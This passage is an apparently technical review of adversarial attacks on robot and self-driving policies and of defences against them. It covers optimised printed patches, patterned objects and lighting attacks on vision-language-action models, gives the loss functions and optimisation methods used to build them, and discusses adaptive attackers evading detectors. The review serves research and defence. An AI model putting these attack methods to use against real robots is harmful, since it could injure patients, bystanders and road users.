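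Jin and colleagues report an average fall of 61% across all their attacks. The published rates show that this is a fall of 61 percentage points, from an average success rate of about 72% to 11%, so the robot lost about 85% of its successes. The average covers all three methods, so it doesn't measure the lighting-like attack alone.

The researchers also tried to push one of the robot's joints in a chosen direction. Fixed noise and noise computed for each frame stopped many tasks but barely steered the joint. The lighting-like changes worked better, shifting the joint by 1.9% to 4.6% of its normal movement per step in the foam task. In suturing the shift was only 0.2% to 0.7%, perhaps because the tissue resisted the needle, though small shifts can add up over a task.

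A surgeon is supposed to supervise such a robot and could intervene. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the foam task and pressed a key when something seemed wrong. They took 5.2 seconds on average to notice the lighting-like attack, by which time the instrument was about 43 millimetres from its normal path. They tended to press the key after the gripper had drifted off the work area or missed its grasp, so they were reacting to the robot's movements rather than the altered picture.

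## What do patches in view do to robots controlled directly from images?

A patch can make a robot fail by hiding something the robot needs to see or by misleading the policy with its printed design. Any opaque object can hide things, so the design matters only if the patch does more harm than a plain obstruction would. For this comparison, the random control is a patch of the same size in the same place, with random colours.

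### How much does the design matter?

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) tested patches on the VLA models π0 and π0.5 in the LIBERO simulator. They pasted a small square over the gripper in the image from the arm's wrist camera. It covered 2% of the image for π0 and 8% for π0.5, which was harder to disrupt. A random patch removed 3.7% of π0's normal success and 6.5% of π0.5's, while an optimised patch removed 99.8% and 99.3%, so almost all of the harm came from the patch's design.

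The position of the patch may partly explain this result. The gripper looks much the same in every wrist image, so covering part of it hides little. *One Patch, Many Policies* instead tested a 25-centimetre square sheet beneath the object the robot had to handle. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, pasted a patch into the images from both of the robot's cameras. The table shows task success rates in simulation from all three studies. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows how much of the total loss also occurred with a random patch.

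| Model | Position of the patch | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Share of loss under random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Over the gripper | 95.0% | 91.6% | 0.2% | 4% |
| π0.5 | Over the gripper | 97.3% | 91.0% | 0.7% | 6% |
| LaWAM | Beneath the object | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 11% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Both camera images, long tasks | 91.0% | 80.0% | 9.0% | 13% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Beneath the object | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 19% |
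| Cosmos Policy | Beneath the object | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | 21% |
| π0 | Beneath the object | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 25% |
| FastWAM | Beneath the object | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 53% |
| OpenVLA | Both camera images, long tasks | 54.2% | 24.2% | 0.8% | 56% |

In most rows, the patch's optimised design accounts for at least three-quarters of the loss. By contrast, random light caused 62% to 91% of the loss from the coloured spotlights in the previous section. The exceptions are FastWAM and OpenVLA, where a random patch alone caused more than half of the loss. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of trials with the random patch and in 58% and 49% with two optimised ones, so optimisation added little.

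Random colours are also an imperfect substitute for everyday objects. From a distance, fine random dots blur into grey, while a magazine cover keeps its large shapes and strong colours. None of these studies reports a control with an ordinary printed picture, which might disrupt the robot more than random dots do.

### When a random patch counts as a successful attack

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that choose a car's path from camera images. Their method, DERAIL, pastes a patch onto the nearest suitable vehicle in a recorded front-camera image. A benchmark then simulates the chosen path and gives it a driving score, which falls if the car would collide, leave the road or drive uncomfortably.

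On one driving log, a random patch had a 100% attack success rate against two of the planners. For one of them, GTRS-Aug, the driving score barely changed and the collision rate stayed at 16.7%. The patch still met the criterion because Bouzidi and colleagues count any drop in the driving score as a success, however small. A patch that only changed the score up or down by chance would succeed about half the time.

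The random patches did about that well across half of the benchmark's test logs:

| Planner | Attack success, random patch | Attack success, optimised patch | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 44.8% | 68.7% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 55.2% | 61.2% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 47.8% | 50.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
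| GTRS-Dense | 41.8% | 52.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

On GTRS-Aug, the attack success rates of the optimised and random patches were only 3 percentage points apart, but the optimised patch more than tripled the collision rate, while the random patch left it unchanged. On GTRS-DP, the optimised patch hardly raised the collision rate.

Bouzidi and colleagues write that random patches did not change any planner's collision rate on the single log, but their results show DiffusionDrive's rate rising from 16.7% to 25%. The optimised patch raised it to 33.3%. All the collision rates for that log are multiples of one-twelfth, so it probably contained 12 scenes. The three rates would then correspond to two, three and four collisions, too few to show that the optimised patch had more effect than the random ones.

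Even the larger test may overstate the danger, because the researchers optimised a separate patch for each log and tested it on the same scenes. The images were also recorded, so they did not change with the path the planner chose.

### Optimising a patch against a policy

An attack on a policy needs an objective defined on movements instead of labels. Let π(o) be the action that the policy chooses for the camera images o, and let o ⊕ p be the same images with patch p in view. An untargeted attack looks for the patch that maximises

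E[ ‖π(o ⊕ p) − π(o)‖² ],

the average squared change in the action over many images. A targeted attack chooses an action a* and minimises

E[ ‖π(o ⊕ p) − a*‖² ].

In both cases, a white-box attacker uses gradients to optimize the patch over images from many moments and tasks, because one fixed patch has to work in all of them. Attackers often add expectation over transformation (EOT) to account for changes in viewpoint and lighting.

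*Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) was an early study of targeted attacks on small drones that use a neural network to follow a person. The attacker mounts a printed image on a second drone, which can carry it anywhere in the first drone's view, and optimises the image and its position together. The study used recorded camera images. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, from the same year, added real flights in which the patches drew a drone away from the person it should have followed.

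An attack can change a car's action a lot without making it dangerous, since the car may drift within its lane without hitting anything. DERAIL therefore rewards paths that continue forward regardless of traffic, move towards the edge of the road or brake abruptly. Bouzidi and colleagues compared it with an attack that only increases the planner's training error, using additive noise of the same strength for both. On GTRS-DP, the collision rate was 50.7% with DERAIL and 17.9% with the other attack.

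The planners add a further difficulty because each one picks the highest-scoring path from a fixed list of between 20 and 16,384. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the choice the same, so the gradient is zero. For the optimisation, DERAIL replaces the chosen path with a weighted average,

τ̂ = Σ softmax(βℓ_v) τ_v,

where τ_v is a candidate path, ℓ_v is its score, and β controls how strongly the average favours high scores. The average shifts gradually towards a dangerous path as that path's score rises. The planner itself still switches all at once. If a safe path scores 2.00 and a dangerous one 1.90, lowering the first by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 is enough to change the choice.

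π0 instead builds its actions in ten steps. It starts with a block of random numbers A and repeatedly applies

A ← A + v(A, o)/10,

where v is the network's estimate of how the numbers should change. Tae and Lee optimise their patch to change v as much as possible in the first step only, because the error then carries through the other nine. Attacking more steps might seem better, but patches optimised against the first three or five steps removed less than 80% of normal success on average.

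The researchers attribute this to conflicting gradients. A colour change that increases the error in the first step tends to reduce it in the last, so the gradients partly cancel when the attacker adds them. A separate test supports this explanation. When they removed the conflicting parts of the gradients, the attacks on three and five steps eliminated 100% of normal success, up from 92% and 77%.

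In the five patched episodes examined closely, the gripper closed within seven steps, before the arm was near any object. Without the patch, it closed at around step 46. With the patch, the arm kept moving, but its closest distance to the object it was supposed to pick up averaged 18.6 centimetres.

The patch's effect also rises sharply past a threshold of colour change. When Tae and Lee let each colour value differ from the starting image by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the patch reduced success by no more than 8.2% from its normal level. With a limit of 0.1, it reduced success by 97%. Printing and room light can easily shift colours by that much, so a patch designed to be barely strong enough might fail once printed.

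### How a small error grows

Suppose a patch pushes a gripper 1 millimetre to the left at every step, and the arm takes 20 steps per second. If nothing corrects the error, the gripper will be 50 millimetres off course after two and a half seconds, which is enough to miss a small object.

Normally, the camera shows that the gripper has drifted, and the policy moves it back. If each correction removes a tenth of the existing error e, then

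e_{t+1} = 0.9e_t + 1.

The error levels off at 10 millimetres, where each correction exactly cancels the next push.

Feedback can also make the error grow faster. A robot that is off course sees views that were rare in its training data, and the policy may respond to them with further mistakes. If these add 5% of the existing error at each step, then

e_{t+1} = 1.05e_t + 1,

and the gripper is about 209 millimetres off course after 50 steps.

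Removing the patch ends the 1-millimetre push in both cases. With correcting feedback, a 10-millimetre error then shrinks to 1 millimetre in about 22 steps. With amplifying feedback, the error keeps growing. A real policy might correct small errors but amplify large ones, and the outcome would then depend on how long the patch stays in view.

Errors also build up between images. In Tae and Lee's tests, the arm made five movements before the policy received a new image. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight movements at a time, which take 0.4 seconds at 20 steps per second.

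### An object that draws the robot towards it

A flat patch looks narrower from the side, and it can drop out of view when the camera is on a moving wrist. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, therefore covered a whole object with an optimised pattern. In their simulation, a robot gripper had to reach a soup can, but not pick it up, while a mustard bottle with the pattern stood nearby.

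The pattern steers the gripper towards the bottle, which also keeps the bottle in view. The loss to minimise is

L = (1 − cos θ) + 0.1D + 0.01S.

Here θ is the angle between the gripper's intended heading and the direction of the bottle, and D is the distance to the bottle after the next movement. S is low when the parts of the image that most affect the policy's action lie on the bottle instead of the can.

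With this pattern, the policy failed to reach the can in 81.8% of simulated trials. A pattern designed only to change the robot's actions, without steering it anywhere in particular, caused failure in 15.2%. Lee and colleagues explain that this second pattern disrupted the robot briefly, but the policy recovered once the bottle left the camera's view. The recovery is an example of the correcting feedback described in the worked example.

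The order of optimisation also mattered, because fine detail is visible only from close up. Optimising the pattern for distant views first and close ones later produced a higher failure rate than mixing all distances (75.4%) or working from near to far (69.4%).

They also compared the object with a flat patch optimised in the same way. When the camera faced the pattern almost directly, failure rates were similar, at 79% for the object and 77% for the flat patch. At angles of 70 to 90 degrees, the object drew the gripper to itself in 34.2% of trials and the flat patch in 10.6%.

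The study reports no control with a random pattern, but the pattern that did not steer the robot is a partial substitute. It also made the bottle look unusual, yet it drew the gripper to the bottle in only 0.04% of trials, so an unusual appearance alone is not enough to attract the gripper under this policy.

For the physical tests, Lee and colleagues made real objects with optimised patterns and used a Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist. The robot had to reach a soup can in one setting and a cube-shaped object in the other. In each setting, they ran 30 trials with a patterned cube and 30 with a patterned cylinder. The first row of the table shows the results for both shapes, and the other rows show results from further tests.

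| Condition | Soup can: missed the target | Soup can: went to the patterned object | Cube: missed the target | Cube: went to the patterned object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73–77% | 60–73% | 60–63% | 50–53% |
| Pattern 40–70% covered | 57% | 43% | 50% | 37% |
| Patterned object moved during the task | 60% | 47% | 50% | 40% |
| Dimmer light | 67–70% | 50–53% | 60–63% | 47–50% |
| Brighter light | 73% | 53–57% | 67% | 50–53% |
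| Changing light | 50% | 37% | 50% | 33% |

In the standard trials, the robot missed its target 82 times out of 120 and went to the patterned object 71 times. The 71 trials are stronger evidence of the pattern's effect, because some of the 82 misses might have happened without it. The study does not report how often the real robot failed when the pattern was absent.

The attack still worked in many trials when other objects hid about half of the pattern, and steady changes in brightness made little difference. Changing light from a monitor clearly weakened it, although Lee and colleagues describe the attack as consistently effective across lighting conditions. If these further tests also used 30 trials each, a 10-percentage-point difference is only three trials, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

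### One sheet seen by two cameras

If an attacker pastes a patch separately into the images from an arm's fixed and wrist cameras, the two copies may not match any single object in the room. *One Patch, Many Policies* avoids this by calculating where the corners of one sheet on the table would appear in each image and stretching the pattern to fit. It also compares distances from the camera at every pixel, so that the gripper or an object in front of the sheet hides the part behind it.

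The researchers optimised the pattern using FastWAM. They compared the network's internal values just before it outputs its movements, H without the patch and H' with it, and maximised

1 − cos(H', H).

This measures how far the patch turns those values away from their normal direction, while a second version measures the size of the change. Neither version specifies a particular wrong movement, so one pattern can disrupt tasks that require different movements. The researchers then placed the finished sheet in the simulated room, and the simulator rendered both views.

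The pattern transferred well to the four models not used to design it. π0 succeeded in 26% of trials with it, fewer than FastWAM's 32.5%. Compared with a random patch, the optimised pattern lowered FastWAM's success by a further 30 percentage points and that of the other models by 38 to 56. The further drop was smaller for FastWAM partly because the random patch had already greatly reduced its success.

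The sheet had its full effect only beneath the target object. Success rates were 24% to 50% with the sheet there, and 50% to 91% with it elsewhere on the table. In six tasks with two objects to move, the researchers put the sheet under the second one. The five models together completed 7 of 300 trials, but in 265 of the 293 failures they had already finished with the first object. An attacker can therefore choose which part of a task to disrupt by moving the same sheet.

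The two-object test did not include a random sheet as a control. Its six tasks came from the long tasks, where a random sheet beneath the first object had cut FastWAM's success from 93% to 42%, so some of the failures might occur with any brightly patterned sheet. The main text reports that printed versions of the adversarial sheets disrupted a real robot but gives no success rates for those trials.

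### After the patch is gone

A robot may look away from a patch, or someone may remove it. To see what happens next, Wu and colleagues saved a simulated robot's state during an attack, removed the patch and let the same policy continue for its remaining steps. They measured time from the point when the patch began to change the robot's movements clearly more than a random patch did.

The researchers also tested whether the patch did more lasting damage than other errors of the same size. In two control conditions, the policy had a clear view, but they added errors to its movements with the same average size as those the patch caused. One control pushed in the same direction throughout the episode, and the other pushed in a new random direction each time the policy planned its next movements. The table shows how often OpenVLA-OFT completed the task after about two seconds of each disturbance.

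| Disturbance before removal | Long tasks | LIBERO-Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Added errors in one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Added errors in changing directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The harm grew the longer the patch stayed in view. If the patch disappeared as soon as it had a clear effect, the robot could still complete 77.9% of the long tasks. This fell to 70.7% if the patch disappeared 0.4 seconds later, and to 64.9% if it disappeared 0.8 seconds later. The final gap between the optimised patch and errors in one direction was 50.7 percentage points (95% interval 37.7 to 62.3), so chance is unlikely to explain it.

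Wu and colleagues do not identify the cause of this difference. The policy may be able to correct a constant push, as in the worked example, while the patch causes a new error that works against each correction. The errors were also matched only by their average size across all parts of the command, so they may have affected different parts. A patch that mainly closed the gripper could do more harm than an equally large error spread over the arm's movements.

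No object left the workspace, and every failed trial ended because the robot ran out of steps, so it might have completed some of those tasks with more time. On a real robot, a collision or a dropped object could make such a failure permanent.

The original OpenVLA, which plans one movement at a time, was more fragile. After about two seconds, it recovered in 3.0% of long tasks with the optimised patch and 42.4% with the random one. This comparison used only 33 episodes, and the two models share most of their network, so it does not show that other kinds of policy would behave the same way.

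### Real robots and unfamiliar models

Most of these results come from simulators or edited images. The table compares the evidence for the four main attacks and shows how well each worked on models the researchers had not used to design it.

| Attack | Where researchers tested it | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT patch over the gripper | Pasted into simulated images | Removed 0.4% to 24.7% of normal success |
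| DERAIL patch on a vehicle | Pasted into recorded images | Not reported for the patch |
| Sheet beneath an object | Rendered in a simulator, with printed versions on a real robot | Lowered success by 46 to 67 percentage points |
| Patterned 3D object | Rendered in a simulator and tested on a real robot | Caused failure in 70% to 78% of simulated trials |

Tae and Lee conclude from their weak transfer results that an effective attack needs access to the robot's own model. Their gripper patch, designed for π0, lowered π0.5's success rate by 8.9% relative to normal, hardly more than the 6.5% for a random patch of the same size. However, *One Patch, Many Policies* also tested DRIFT, using FastWAM to optimise a large sheet beneath the object. That sheet cut π0's success rate from 93% to 34.8%, even though the optimisation never used π0. The gripper patch may therefore have transferred poorly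 more because of its small size and fixed position than because of the method.

The patterned 3D object had an easier transfer test than the sheet. The other policies it was tested on used different vision networks, but they controlled the gripper in the same task. An attacker facing an unknown robot would also have to guess its task and camera position. The five models tested with the sheet differ in more than their vision networks and perform many tasks.

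Patches may affect a robot less when it moves through a building. *Towards Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) attached patches to objects and adjusted their patterns and transparency to work from several viewpoints without attracting much attention. The patches reduced navigation success by an average of 22.39%, far less than the best patches against robot arms. A navigating robot may see the patch for only part of its route, while an arm at a table often has it in view for the whole task. The models, tasks and patches also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from movement.

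## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Adversarial training against faint noise protects unevenly against patches, so researchers have looked for defences better suited to patches and light. A defence has to work under attack without reducing accuracy, slowing decisions or raising false alarms too much when there is no attack. The hardest test is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get round it.

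### Training on occluded images

Adversarial training can use patches instead of noise. The aim is to find the model weights θ that achieve

min_θ E[ max_{m,p} L(f_θ((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), y) ].

Here f_θ is the model, y is the correct label for image x, L is the model's error, m marks the patch's position, and p is its content. The inner maximum finds the patch that causes the most error in the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Each adjustment can create new weak points, so the search for patches must continue throughout training.

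In their 2019 work on rectangular patches, Wu and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with the grey-rectangle search described earlier. This search is still slow, because a rectangle of 100 × 50 pixels, one of the sizes they used on faces, has 21,875 possible positions in a 224 × 224 image. Their faster version used gradients to shortlist 30 positions on faces and 10 on traffic signs. The shortcut lowered accuracy against stop sign stickers from the 90.5% reported earlier to about 85%.

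The defence slightly reduced accuracy on clean images, from 98.7% to about 95% across all 16 types of sign, but the defended model still recognised every unaltered stop sign. It needed no extra computation after training.

The accuracy against stickers was measured against an attacker who knows the defended model's weights. The protection carried over from rectangles to stickers of a different shape, but not to patterned face masks.

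### Training robots on laser and projector patterns

Lu and colleagues applied a simpler version of this idea to VLA models. They added simulated camera attacks to 30% of the training data, choosing the type and strength at random instead of searching for the worst case. The table shows OpenVLA's average success rate over four LIBERO suites, calculated from the published results. All the attacks are at medium strength.

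| Condition | Before defence training | After defence training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.5% | 73.7% |
| Laser shone into the camera | 52.5% | 70.4% |
| Projected image | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Coloured stripes from a flickering laser | 24.4% | 68.2% |
| Coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference | 42.6% | 61.6% |
| Image cut and wrongly joined by interference | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0.1% | 44.4% |

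The training helped a lot against lasers but hardly at all against projection. On long tasks, success under projection fell slightly, from 14.0% to 11.8%, although Lu and colleagues write that performance improved across the board. A laser leaves much the same pattern each time, which may make it easier to learn to ignore than a projected picture.

The other three models had less to gain because medium-strength attacks had harmed them less. The largest improvement among them was in OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under blur, which rose from 68.4% to 96.5%. Lu and colleagues put the average drop in success on clean images at about 3%, but in their results it averages 1.4 percentage points across the four models. π0 dropped more on long tasks, by almost 8 points.

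The paper describes the result as robustness to unfamiliar disturbances, but the tests used the same six types of attack as the training. A fairer test would leave one type out of training and test the defended model on it. The paper also tests the defended models only in simulation and against medium-strength attacks, so the results don't show whether the training would help against stronger attacks or on the real arm.

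### How a colour defence made a robot ignore colour

A policy can learn to withstand adversarial light by ignoring the image properties that the light changes. Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA on images with randomly altered hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The hue could shift to any other colour, so a red ball might appear green or blue.

In simulation, this broad colour augmentation seemed to solve the problem. Under the optimised spotlight, the model succeeded in 78.8% of LIBERO-Spatial trials, 93.2% of LIBERO-Object trials and 47.2% of LIBERO-10 trials, all within 4 percentage points of its results in normal light. The only clear drop in normal-light success was on LIBERO-10, where the model succeeded in 50.2% of trials, compared with 58.4% for the undefended model.

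Watanabe and colleagues then converted the camera images to greyscale. The undefended model's success rate fell to 0% on two suites and 10% on the third. The model with broad augmentation did about as well as before, scoring 90.5% on LIBERO-Object in grey and 89.8% in colour. It had learned to do the tasks without colour. This was not apparent from its ordinary LIBERO scores because the tasks rarely require a robot to choose between objects that differ only in colour.

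This test shows that the model did not need to distinguish colours, but not that it had lost the ability to. The undefended model may also have failed partly because grey images were unfamiliar. Trials on a real arm, which had to pick up the red or blue ball as instructed, gave clearer evidence. In normal light, SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of these trials without the defence and 48.8% with broad augmentation.

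With broad augmentation, the arm completed 39 of 80 trials and grasped the wrong ball in another 37. It could still pick up a ball, but it chose the right one about half the time, as expected by chance.

Watanabe and colleagues propose an alternative, ChromaGuard, which varies the same properties except hue. The table compares the two defences on the real arm. Each figure for the single-ball task comes from 40 trials, and each for the two-ball task from 80.

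| Model and training | One ball, normal light | One ball, coloured lamp | Two balls, normal light | Two balls, coloured lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, broad augmentation | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5, broad augmentation | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

For SmolVLA on the two-ball task in normal light, the 95% intervals are about 38% to 60% with broad augmentation, 69% to 86% with no defence, and 88% to 98% with ChromaGuard. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain either the harm from broad augmentation or the benefit of leaving hue unchanged. Under the lamp, the interval for ChromaGuard is 80% to 94%. On the single-ball task, where colour doesn't matter, the two defences did equally well under the lamp.

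ChromaGuard helped π0.5 grasp a ball under the lamp but did not help it choose the ball of the right colour. After defence training, the model completed 41 of 80 two-ball trials in normal light and grasped the wrong ball in the other 39. It had also chosen at about chance level before defence training, and Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its original training is responsible.

A harder test used red and pink balls. These have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, both of which ChromaGuard varies. SmolVLA with ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of trials in normal light and 72.5% under the lamp. In all 11 failures under the lamp, the arm grasped the wrong ball.

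The range of variation also mattered. ChromaGuard multiplies brightness by anything from 0.2 to 3 and saturation by 0 to 4. With much narrower ranges, success on the red and blue balls under the lamp was 45.0%. Keeping saturation fixed as well as hue made almost no difference, with success at 87.5%.

It is slightly surprising that ChromaGuard works at all against a coloured lamp, which can shift hue in the image. Strongly increasing saturation exaggerates faint tints, which may help train the model to handle coloured light.

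ChromaGuard's training objective is the same kind of min-max problem as before, but Watanabe and colleagues replace the inner maximum with random sampling, which adds no significant computation. They do not say whether they searched for a new lamp against each defended model, and in simulation the optimised lamp did no more harm to the defended model than random ones did. They also did not test a lamp that changes in response to the robot during the task. The results are strong evidence that the defence works against the fixed lamps they used, but weaker evidence that it works against an adaptive attacker.

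### A guarantee from hiding parts of the image

A defender could cover a patch if they knew where it was. Because they don't, *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) covers every possible position in turn and compares the model's predictions.

Suppose an attacker can alter any one of six vertical strips in an image of a stop sign. The defender makes six copies of the image, covers a different strip in each with a grey bar, and runs a classifier on them all. If the image is clean, the classifier labels every copy "stop".

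The attacker now puts a patch in the third strip. In one of the copies, the grey bar covers the whole patch, so that copy is identical to the one made from the clean image and still gives "stop". The attacker might control the other five answers, but if any of them becomes "speed limit", the answers disagree and the defender raises an alarm. If none does, the answer remains "stop". The attacker therefore cannot make the system accept "speed limit" without an alarm.

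The guarantee depends on all six clean copies giving the right answer. Suppose covering the third strip hides the lettering and makes the classifier answer "speed limit". An attacker who puts a patch on that strip and changes the other five answers to "speed limit" gets a unanimous wrong answer. Without an attack, this image would cause a false alarm, because one copy disagrees with the other five.

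McCoyd and colleagues reduce false alarms by using overlapping masks. For a 5 × 5 pixel patch in a 32 × 32 photograph, they use a 7 × 7 mask, which has 676 possible positions. Wherever the patch is, nine neighbouring mask positions cover it completely. Each group of nine votes for a class if the average confidence in that class, ignoring the lowest value, reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The system gives an answer if all the votes agree and raises an alarm if they differ.

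The defence certifies an image only if every group votes for the correct class, because an attacker could exploit an abstention. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at three thresholds. Normal accuracy counts false alarms as errors.

| Threshold for a vote | Normal accuracy | Images with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Medium | 90.6% | 62.1% |
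| High | 92.4% | 43.8% |

The same classifier had an accuracy of 92.5% without the defence. A defender can therefore keep nearly all of that accuracy and certify fewer than half of the images, or certify about three-quarters and accept many more false alarms and errors. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* had earlier used a different method, which achieved a normal accuracy of 47.8% and certified 30.3% of images.

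The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence, but it covers only one patch of a known shape and maximum size, here 2.4% of the image. An alarm also counts as a success, so an attacker who only wants to stop a robot can still do so.

Computation is a larger obstacle for robots. For a 50 × 50 pixel patch in a 224 × 224 image, moving the mask one pixel at a time would require almost 30,000 runs of the model per image. Moving it 16 pixels at a time cuts this to about 80, but a robot making five decisions a second would still need about 400 runs a second. With 16-pixel steps, each mask would also have to be 98 pixels wide by McCoyd and colleagues' formula, which would hide 19% of the image.

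### When the answer is a movement or a distance

The proof above depends on whether labels match, so it could apply directly to a yes-or-no command, such as whether to close a gripper. But most of a robot's commands are continuous, and two masked images will rarely produce exactly the same movement.

A defender could instead allow a small tolerance τ. The robot computes a movement from each masked copy, stops if the results differ by more than τ, and otherwise carries out one of them. At least one copy hides the whole patch, so its movement is the same as it would be without an attack. If the robot doesn't stop, the chosen movement is within τ of that one. If the clean copies would have differed from each other by at most s, the patch can change the robot's movement by no more than

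τ + s.

With s = 1 millimetre and τ = 2 millimetres, the limit is 3 millimetres per step. Errors of that size can still add up, as with the drifting gripper earlier, so the limit does not guarantee that the robot completes its task.

The tolerance also has to allow for legitimate differences between actions. Some masked copies might lead the robot to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, causing a false alarm. Averaging the actions would be worse, because it might steer the robot straight into the obstacle. Policies such as π0, which start from random numbers, would need the same random numbers for every copy so that chance alone did not cause disagreement.

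Depth maps raise a different problem because the model must predict a distance for every pixel. Any mask that completely hides a patch also hides the surface beneath it, so the model has to infer the distance there from the surroundings. It might predict a smooth wall where a small obstacle stands. Masking could still limit how much of the depth map a patch affects, since some masks hide a patch on a car but leave the rest of the car visible. With stereo cameras, the defender would have to hide the patch in both images.

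### Finding and removing a patch

Finding the patch first would avoid the need for hundreds of masks, but attackers can then target the detector. McCoyd and colleagues discuss two early methods. One looks for regions with an unusually strong influence on the classifier's answer and fills them in from their surroundings. The other smooths fine detail in the image. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* reports adaptive attacks that defeated both. To defeat the first, for example, a patch must mislead the classifier while escaping the rule used to find it.

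A detector on a robot also has to work quickly, since the patch-removal tests described earlier showed that a patch does more harm the longer it stays in view. Removing a patch from the image can't restore what it was hiding. If an opaque sticker blocks the camera's view of a cup, filling in the image may produce a plausible table with no cup on it.

### Protecting a policy's attention

*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) aims to stop a patch from affecting the policy. Many VLA models use attention, a set of weights that determines how much each part of the image contributes to the next movement. The weights add up to 1, so if a patch gets more weight, the gripper and the target object get less.

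The defence starts with two copies of the same model. A fixed copy receives clean images, while the other receives the same images with an optimised patch and learns to respond as the fixed copy does. The training minimises

L = 0.5L_features + L_attention + 0.3L_geometry + 0.3L_time.

L_features keeps the image encoder's output close to normal, and L_attention penalises differences between the two copies' attention weights. L_geometry preserves the relationships between relevant parts of the image, and L_time keeps attention moving normally from one step to the next. Only the image encoder changes, so the defended robot needs no extra computation while it works.

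The table shows OpenVLA's average success rate in the LIBERO simulator, converted from failure rates. The earlier defence trained the encoder to keep its overall output the same when a patch is present, but did not protect attention.

| Training | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.8% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Earlier patch defence | 73.5% | 72.8% | 3.4% |
| VLAGuard | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.1% |

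VLAGuard kept almost all of the model's normal success. Much of its protection comes from the attention term, without which success under the optimised patch fell to 12.5%.

Yin and Zhang optimised the final patch with direct access to the defended encoder, which is a much stronger test than reusing an old patch. But the attack was designed mainly to draw the model's attention to the patch, which the model had been trained to resist. An attacker who knew this might instead optimise the patch to change the robot's movements directly. Success also stayed between 74% and 76% under three other attacks, two of which target movements, but Yin and Zhang describe re-optimising only the attention attack. They acknowledge that future attackers might use patches resembling the objects named in the instruction.

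The physical tests covered five tasks on a real arm, with 100 trials per task in each condition. The undefended policy succeeded in 71.6% of trials without a patch and 23.0% with the printed patch. VLAGuard raised success with the patch to 67.4%, while the earlier defence raised it to 40.6%. With 500 trials per condition, these differences are too large to be due to chance.

The physical tests did not include the defended policy without a patch, so they do not show how the defence affects a real robot's performance when no patch is present. They also did not include a random printed patch. Still, they are the strongest physical evidence for a patch defence among the studies here, because they measured completed tasks on a real robot.

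### Adding depth or another camera

A depth sensor seems a natural backup for a colour camera, since a printed patch can change an object's colours without changing its measured shape. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a classifier that combines colour and depth images. On a set of household objects, the classifier's accuracy was 95.0% with both types of image, 88.7% with colour alone and 82.0% with depth alone.

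Patches applied only to the colour image harmed the classifier that combined colour and depth almost as much as they harmed the colour-only one. The depth image was still correct, but the network had learned to depend heavily on colour. Using depth alone would not solve the problem. The depth-only classifier was only 40.4% accurate on a second set of objects, because some of them, such as a ball and an orange, have almost the same shape.

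Zheng and colleagues therefore added a detector. For each class, it stores the average C of the network's internal values R(x) over the training images. It rejects a new image if

‖R(x) − C‖ > β,

where C belongs to the predicted class. They chose β so that the detector would reject 10% of clean images.

The researchers then attacked the system with patches designed to cause a wrong label without triggering the detector. The defended classifier resisted these attacks better than the undefended one, but its advantage shrank as the patches grew and made images look more like another class to the network. The accuracy figures under attack count every rejected image as correct, which partly explains why a small patch could raise the defended system's measured accuracy.

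A false alarm rate of 10% is high for a robot. If each image had an independent 10% chance of being falsely rejected, the robot would have about an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 images. It could wait for several rejections in a row before stopping, but that would give an attacker longer to affect its movements.

The tests changed only stored colour images. A real patch might affect both sensors, since the stereo patterns described earlier also disrupted an Intel RealSense depth camera. A second colour camera has a similar weakness if both cameras see the same patch or lamp. The arm in Lu and colleagues' physical trials had a fixed camera and a wrist camera, but the laser still caused every trial to fail.

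Redundant sensors are more likely to help if they fail for different reasons and the robot compares their results before combining them. If a model estimates from a colour image that a wall is 5 metres away and a time-of-flight sensor measures 2 metres, the robot can stop or use the shorter distance. A network that simply receives both inputs may learn to ignore the correct one.

### When light covers most of the image

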